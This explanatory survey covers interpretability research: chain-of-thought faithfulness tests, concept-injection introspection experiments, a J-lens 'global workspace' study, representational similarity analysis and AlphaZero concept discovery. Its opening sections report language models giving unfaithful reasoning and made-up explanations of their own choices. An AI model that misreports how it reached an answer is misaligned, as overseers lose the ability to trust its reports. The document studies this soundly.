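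Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looks for it in ordinary yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and gives a different argument each time. One such pair could be a mistake, but if the model does this repeatedly, a preference for "yes" is probably shaping its arguments. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful in this study, but not completely faithful.

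### Changing the chain

Another test alters the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If inserting an error in a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not rely on that step.

One test compares a model's answers with and without a chain of thought, and treats an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning came after the decision. By this measure, faithfulness increased in models with up to 13 billion parameters and then fell in larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this result. If a model is right 95% of the time both with and without the chain, at least 90% of its answers must be the same in both conditions. An accurate model will therefore look unfaithful by this measure, even if it uses the chain whenever it writes one.

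*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning* cites a more general objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. The tests can show that a chain of reasoning is unfaithful, but a chain that passes may still leave out much of the mechanism.

### Concept injection

Checking a report on an internal state is difficult unless the researcher knows what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by creating the state artificially. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

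1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer while the model answers.
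4. Repeat the question without the injection.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, answered coherently and reported the detection before writing the word. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without injection.

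Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. But a correct report from Opus 4.1 is still good evidence that someone injected the concept, while a denial is only weak evidence that no one did. In one trial with "ocean" as the injected concept, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Several simpler explanations could account for the successes, and Lindsey tested them separately:

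| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes the model say yes to anything | Unrelated questions that it normally answers with no | No increase in yes answers |
| Claiming a detection gives it an excuse to mention the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Random vectors | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, at a much higher strength |

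Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that detects activations unusual for their context. The mechanism could be quite narrow, and the experiments do not identify it. They also do not show whether the rest of what the model wrote is accurate, such as its claims about how an injected thought felt.

Another experiment shows that a single answer can be partly based on a model's internal state and partly made up. Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 an unrelated sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in "bread" as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activations for the earlier sentence, it tended to accept the word as intended. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's judgement evidently depended on its earlier activations. But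 the model also made up a reason for having thought of bread.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation. The model reported 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% when given a document arguing that AI introspection was possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document had not simply made the model say yes more often.

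The model's answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The amount rose from 0.61 bits without the document to 1.05 bits with it; perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Even when the model's answer denied the injection, its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it lacks access to that state.

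Later tests define success in different ways, so a detection rate means little without the rules used to score it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) includes a version in which the model must begin its answer with 1 or 2, so it commits to an answer before naming a concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades noticing a thought separately from identifying it. A model that denies an injection but mentions its "usual thoughts" about the right word doesn't count as having noticed the injection.

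### Representations that a model can put into words

Concept injection tests one state at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study published in July 2026, instead tried to find all the representations that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later. It uses the matrix

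J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

where the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying J and then the model's output weights to an activation vector gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging matters because a change that promotes "Paris" in just one text may reflect that text alone, whereas one that promotes it in many texts suggests a general representation of Paris.

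Each token has its own direction, or J-lens vector. The J-space is everything that combinations of a few of these vectors, typically up to 25, can represent. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer.

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so changing them should change what a model reports. Experiments on concepts that the model uses but never writes are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. The J-lens showed "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's intermediate layers, and when the researchers swapped its vector for the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

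A vector for "spider" might also contain a trace of "8", so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answers themselves. The concept swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network's layers, which suggests the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

They also tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of the concept would work as well. They built concept vectors without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The first column of results below is for a task in which the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and names it. The second is for two-step questions like the one about the spider.

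| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder made up most of each concept vector but had much less effect. The last row suggests that even this effect came mainly from later layers putting the concept back into the J-space.

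### Using information without reporting it

A model can also use information without having it ready to report. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke the new line in roughly the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

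A model can accurately report a quantity using a different representation from the one that guides its behaviour, so a correct self-report may not be evidence of how the model performed the task.

The lens also reveals intermediate results more readily than the methods that produced them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. This is good evidence that the model worked in stages, but it does not show how the model added 4 and 17. A model could correctly report that it had reached 21 and still give a false account of the addition.

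Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but had little effect on answering multiple-choice questions or judging the sentiment of a text. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that written steps can replace some of what the model would otherwise hold in its J-space. If so, the chain of thought helps the model solve these problems, though it may omit some of the reasoning.

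A milder version of the same intervention made Claude's descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, and it did the same to Claude's descriptions of what an imaginary person experiences while waiting for bad news. This suggests that the vivid language comes from a general ability to write about experience, so such language is weak evidence that the model is observing itself.

### What "global workspace" means

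The term "workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they can all use. Gurnee and colleagues apply the term to the J-space because the model can report the J-space's contents, change them when instructed, reason with them and use them in many tasks, while much routine processing does not need them. They do not claim that the model has the same architecture as a brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

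Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues mostly accept that it found something important but disagree about how much it establishes.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and competes for limited space, but they think the study only partly shows this. They also compare Haiku's false account of addition to the way people often invent explanations for their own choices.

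Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, and the strongest is that the stream has the structure the theory describes. They find good evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. The J-lens picks out vectors by their influence on later words, so we would expect those vectors to have wide effects even if they had little else in common.

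Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the central results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he regards the J-lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and sometimes wrongly suggest others. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence that the model works in separate steps is less clear for Qwen than for Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings neither demonstrate nor rule out subjective experience.

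### Which check each report needs

Before a report counts as evidence of mechanism, it needs a check that does not rely on the model's word:

| Kind of report | Independent check |
|---|---|
| Explanation after the answer | Change the internal step that the explanation describes, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. New questions on which the stated method and a rival give different answers can test the strategy, but not the internal steps. |
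| Chain of thought | Change a written step or a hint, and see whether the answer follows. Compare this with repeated runs in which nothing changes. |
| Report on an internal state | Create a known state, and compare the reports with those from runs without it. Count only reports that the model could not have inferred from its own text. |

The check has to cover the exact statement the researcher wants to use. In the bread experiment, Opus 4.1's judgement that it had meant the word would pass the third check, but the reason it gave for choosing the word would need a separate check.

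## Measuring how far a system's concepts differ from human ones

A language model's account of its reasoning tends to sound human whether or not its concepts are, so researchers also need to compare concepts without relying on words. They can look at which things a system treats as alike. Someone who thinks of tomatoes as fruit will judge them more similar to strawberries than someone who thinks of them as salad vegetables will, even if both call them tomatoes.

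### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this idea into a measurement in three steps:

1. Present the same items to two systems.
2. Record how far apart each system places every pair of items. For people, the distances can come from ratings or choices. For a network, they can come from its activations.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.

RSA compares only distances, so it works even if one system represents an item with thousands of numbers and the other only gives ratings.

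Suppose people rate how different four things are on a scale from 0 to 10, and two networks place the same things at these distances:

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry and lemon | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Fire engine and yellow taxi | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Strawberry and fire engine | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Lemon and yellow taxi | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Strawberry and yellow taxi | 9 | 5 | 9 |
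| Lemon and fire engine | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The correlation between two columns x and y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For people and network A, this gives 27 / 28.3 = 0.95. Network A uses smaller numbers, but like people it puts fruit with fruit and vehicles with vehicles. For people and network B, the result is −14.7 / 57.3 = −0.26, because network B groups things by colour.

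### Odd-one-out choices

Large studies often get their distances from the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Two objects count as similar if participants tend to keep them together whatever the third object is.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this task to compare people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Its 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, of which the study used about 0.44%. It collected 4.7 million choices from each model and compared them with 4.7 million that an earlier study had collected from 12,340 people. People and Gemini saw pictures, while ChatGPT received only the objects' names and short descriptions.

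The researchers used each set of choices to derive dimensions that could explain it. Each object has a weight on every dimension, which is never negative and usually zero. The program calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding the products. It adjusts the weights until the most similar pair in a triplet is usually the pair the participant kept together.

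In an invented example, a strawberry has a weight of 2 for food and 1 for red, a lemon has 2 for food, and a fire engine has 2 for vehicles and 1 for red. The similarity is 4 between the strawberry and the lemon, 1 between the strawberry and the fire engine, and 0 between the lemon and the fire engine. The predicted probability that the fire engine is the odd one out is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 94%.

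| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions per object that explain nearly all choices | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

The noise ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could expect, because the same triplet does not always get the same answer. The first two rows show how well the dimensions summarise each system's own choices, so they are not evidence that the models choose as people do. The researchers chose 66 dimensions for the models to match the human data, so the fact that all three have the same number is not a finding.

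The evidence of similarity is that all three systems had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black and several shapes, and the models had narrower categories such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people can recognise vegetables too, but may count them as food when they compare objects.

ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions is weak evidence that it has no concept of colour, because the descriptions it was given rarely needed to mention the pictured object's colour. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of the individual pictures brought language models' choices closer to human ones. Both models are also several generations old.

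*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the same human choices with 20 million from VGG-16, an older network trained to classify pictures. For each set of three pictures, the researchers calculated which two produced the most similar activations near VGG-16's output and treated the third as the network's choice.

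RSA gave a correlation of 0.55 between people and the network. To explain this correlation, the researchers derived 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts classified the dimensions without knowing which system each came from. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, whereas a much larger share of the network's concerned how things look. The researchers found the same visual bias in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

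Even matching dimensions could differ in detail. Both people and the network had a dimension for animals, but the network's gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Heat maps and artificially generated pictures, two common tools for interpreting networks, had made the network's dimensions seem meaningful and consistent. The mismatch became clear only when the researchers compared the pictures on which people and the network disagreed. Mahner and colleagues also found many triplets for which people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

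### How the question affects the distances

A model's concepts can seem more or less like human ones depending on how researchers measure the distances between concepts. Du and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures. Distances calculated from its odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human distances, but those calculated from its activations had a correlation of only 0.42. The activations came from the part of the model that processes pictures, so the later parts may have brought the choices closer to human ones.

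*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports a similar problem with different kinds of question. A language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in the distances between concepts estimated from people's choices, but its judgements of how similar two things were accounted for only 14%. People's answers gave much the same structure whichever way researchers asked. The model may have no stable set of concepts, or it may have one but be bad at judging pairs, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence. A single odd-one-out experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

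Raw distances can also understate what a network has in common with people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a linear transformation of a network's activations, learned from one set of human responses, brought its distances substantially closer to human responses in two other sets. If network B had recorded both colour and kind but given colour much more weight, rebalancing the two would make its distances resemble network A's. Network B would then differ from people in which property dominates, since it would have information about both.

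### Do capable models converge?

Some researchers expect differences between systems to shrink as the systems improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should represent that world in a similar way.

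They measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours:

alignment = average of (neighbours shared by both systems / k)

where *k* is the number of nearest neighbours considered for each item. In the earlier example with *k* = 1, the strawberry's nearest neighbour is the lemon for people and network A, but the fire engine for network B. The alignment with people is 1 for network A and 0 for network B.

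Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models. Models that could solve more tasks were more like each other than weaker models were. They also compared models trained only on text with models trained only on pictures, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They used the measure to check whether captions that were neighbours in the language model belonged to pictures that were neighbours in the vision model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match the vision models.

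Huh and colleagues give several reasons for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. A larger network is also more likely to reach the best representation. But they accept that some inputs lack information that others contain. Touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, so a system that learned only from touch could not converge completely with one that learned from pictures.

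Later work has challenged both the evidence and its interpretation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their objection is that some of the apparent convergence may come from the growing number of possible accidental correlations. One could test for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and measuring how much alignment remained.

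*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models arrange meanings in similar ways but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe models as converging toward a representation of the probabilities of events in the world. The paper objects that those probabilities are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge on them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to both animals and cages, it could represent "animal" and sometimes make mistakes, or it could correctly represent "animal or cage". We can't determine which from correlations alone. The animal dimension in VGG-16 is a real example.

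Partial convergence has better support. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from various vision networks and found some that recur across designs and training tasks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that among 162 models, those with more widely shared dimensions predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain more accurately (r = 0.74). This correlation makes it less likely that the shared dimensions are just a product of how engineers build networks.

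Models could still become more like each other without becoming more like people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the size and design of vision models had essentially no effect on how well they matched human odd-one-out choices, while the training data and training task had a much larger effect. The models they tested date from 2022 or earlier, but the result shows why agreement between networks can't replace a comparison with people.

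### Similar distances from different mechanisms

A high RSA correlation does not show that two systems use the same concepts, because different properties can produce the same distances. Suppose we replace the lemon and the fire engine in the earlier example with a raspberry and a yellow school bus. People would group the two fruits together and the two vehicles together. Network B would form the same groups because both fruits are red and both vehicles are yellow. The correlation would be close to 1, even though network B has no concept of fruit.

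Large collections of natural pictures contain many such overlaps. Animals tend to have fur and appear against grass, and tools tend to be hard and shiny. Testers can handle a suspected overlap as they would a shortcut, by choosing items for which the two properties lead to different distances. The original four items would do this for colour and kind.

Even if two systems represent the same properties, they may use them differently. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks' representations of numbers could score as nearly identical under RSA, although the networks add in different ways.

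Two networks can also produce identical outputs from representations that differ greatly in how well organised they are. Kumar and colleagues develop this idea in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which criticises the belief that representations improve as models grow. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are

- **fractured**, so that a network handles in several separate pieces what it could handle once;
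- **entangled**, so that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe but respond differently to interventions. For example, two programs might draw the same butterfly, one by drawing a wing and mirroring it, the other by drawing each wing separately. Comparing the pictures can't distinguish the programs. But if we change the size of a wing inside each program, only the first still draws a symmetrical butterfly.

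Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks suggests that broad training might eliminate the badly organised version, because a program that also had to draw butterflies of every size would do better with the mirror. This is plausible, but more than one solution could remain, since the program could also learn separate rules for each wing at every size it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't always hold either, since the network that learned to add modulo 113 eventually replaced its memorised answers with one general method.

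Another reply is that RSA was never meant to reveal a mechanism. The distances are the right evidence for whether a system groups objects as people do. To claim that it does so for the same reasons, researchers also need to test items that separate the possible reasons, or intervene on the dimensions that seem to match.

### Looking for concepts that people lack

Comparing a system with people on human categories is unlikely to reveal a concept that people don't have. Chess is a convenient place to look for one, because AlphaZero plays better than any person and never learned from human games. It still learned much of what people know about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations.

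In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful, has no irrelevant parts, and could be taught by one player to another. They also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, so their method would miss concepts with a more complicated form.

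AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In each position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction v such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step, where z stands for the activations. If the activations were (3, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 2) for the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) would qualify because it gives 3 and 1, but (0, 1) would not because it gives 1 and 2. The method favours directions with few non-zero numbers. For plans that work by preventing something, it reverses the inequality.

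The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) first tested its method on positions that people had already labelled, to check that it could find real concepts. It reports that the directions correctly separated 99% of new examples for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

They then searched for unknown concepts in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This search produced many candidates, which had to pass two tests.

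To test whether each concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. Training on these positions improved its performance on new examples of the concept much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement did not come only from playing better chess in general. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

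**Novelty.** The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced activations with 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. They then tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

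"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept a concept only if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, however many directions the comparison used. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts left after earlier filtering. Passing the test does not show that no person has ever thought of a concept, since players may know ideas that they rarely use.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, next saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

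| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. In the line it calculated, White later gives up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for two pieces worth six. Without the pawn move, this would lose. Players know that provoking a weakness can be useful and that a queen sacrifice can win by force, but this sacrifice brings only a long-term advantage, which goes against the principles people usually learn. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

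Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. If the changes were whole numbers of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

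It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts, because they may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who look for surprising ideas all the time. A control like the one they used with the student network would have been more convincing. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much as the others, the specific concepts would not have been responsible.

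Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether an idea works. Suppose a network trained on protein sequences had a feature, perhaps found with a sparse autoencoder, that was active at places with no known function. The feature might mark something biologists have yet to discover, a known function missing from the database, or just a pattern in which proteins people have chosen to sequence. Researchers could not tell which from a good match with known biology elsewhere. They would have to alter the protein at those places in a laboratory and see whether it stopped working in the way they predicted from the feature, with changes at other places as a control.

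### Whether machine concepts need new words

Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for their main example had in common. They described the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, but warned that this might not capture it fully. They also drew a graph connecting it to already named concepts, such as control of space. Any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like familiar ones, because the words already have meanings.

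Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Understanding a machine is then partly a problem of communication, since people need to refer to its concepts and teach it their own. The paper therefore argues that researchers should invent words for these concepts. A good new word has to be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. A list of every activation would be too detailed, for example, and "good position" would be too vague.

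They created one new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. The experiments show that people can use new words to control a model. But length and variety are human concepts that the model was taught, so the experiments don't show that people can learn a machine's concepts through new words. The grandmasters' results are better evidence that people can learn such concepts, although the grandmasters learned from examples without any new words.

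A long description in ordinary words may be enough to explain an unfamiliar concept, but a short name saves repeating it. People can state many of the unintended rules from ConceptARC in a sentence or two, even if few would have thought of them. Researchers have already coined names for some concepts, such as "induction head", which is useful because it refers to a definite procedure that they can test for in other models.

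A name for an AlphaZero concept would have to meet a similar standard. Schut and colleagues' puzzles could be adapted to test whether it does. One group of players could learn the new word with examples, and another could study the same examples with a description in ordinary language. If the first group then predicted AlphaZero's moves in new positions better than the second, the word would have conveyed something that the description had not.
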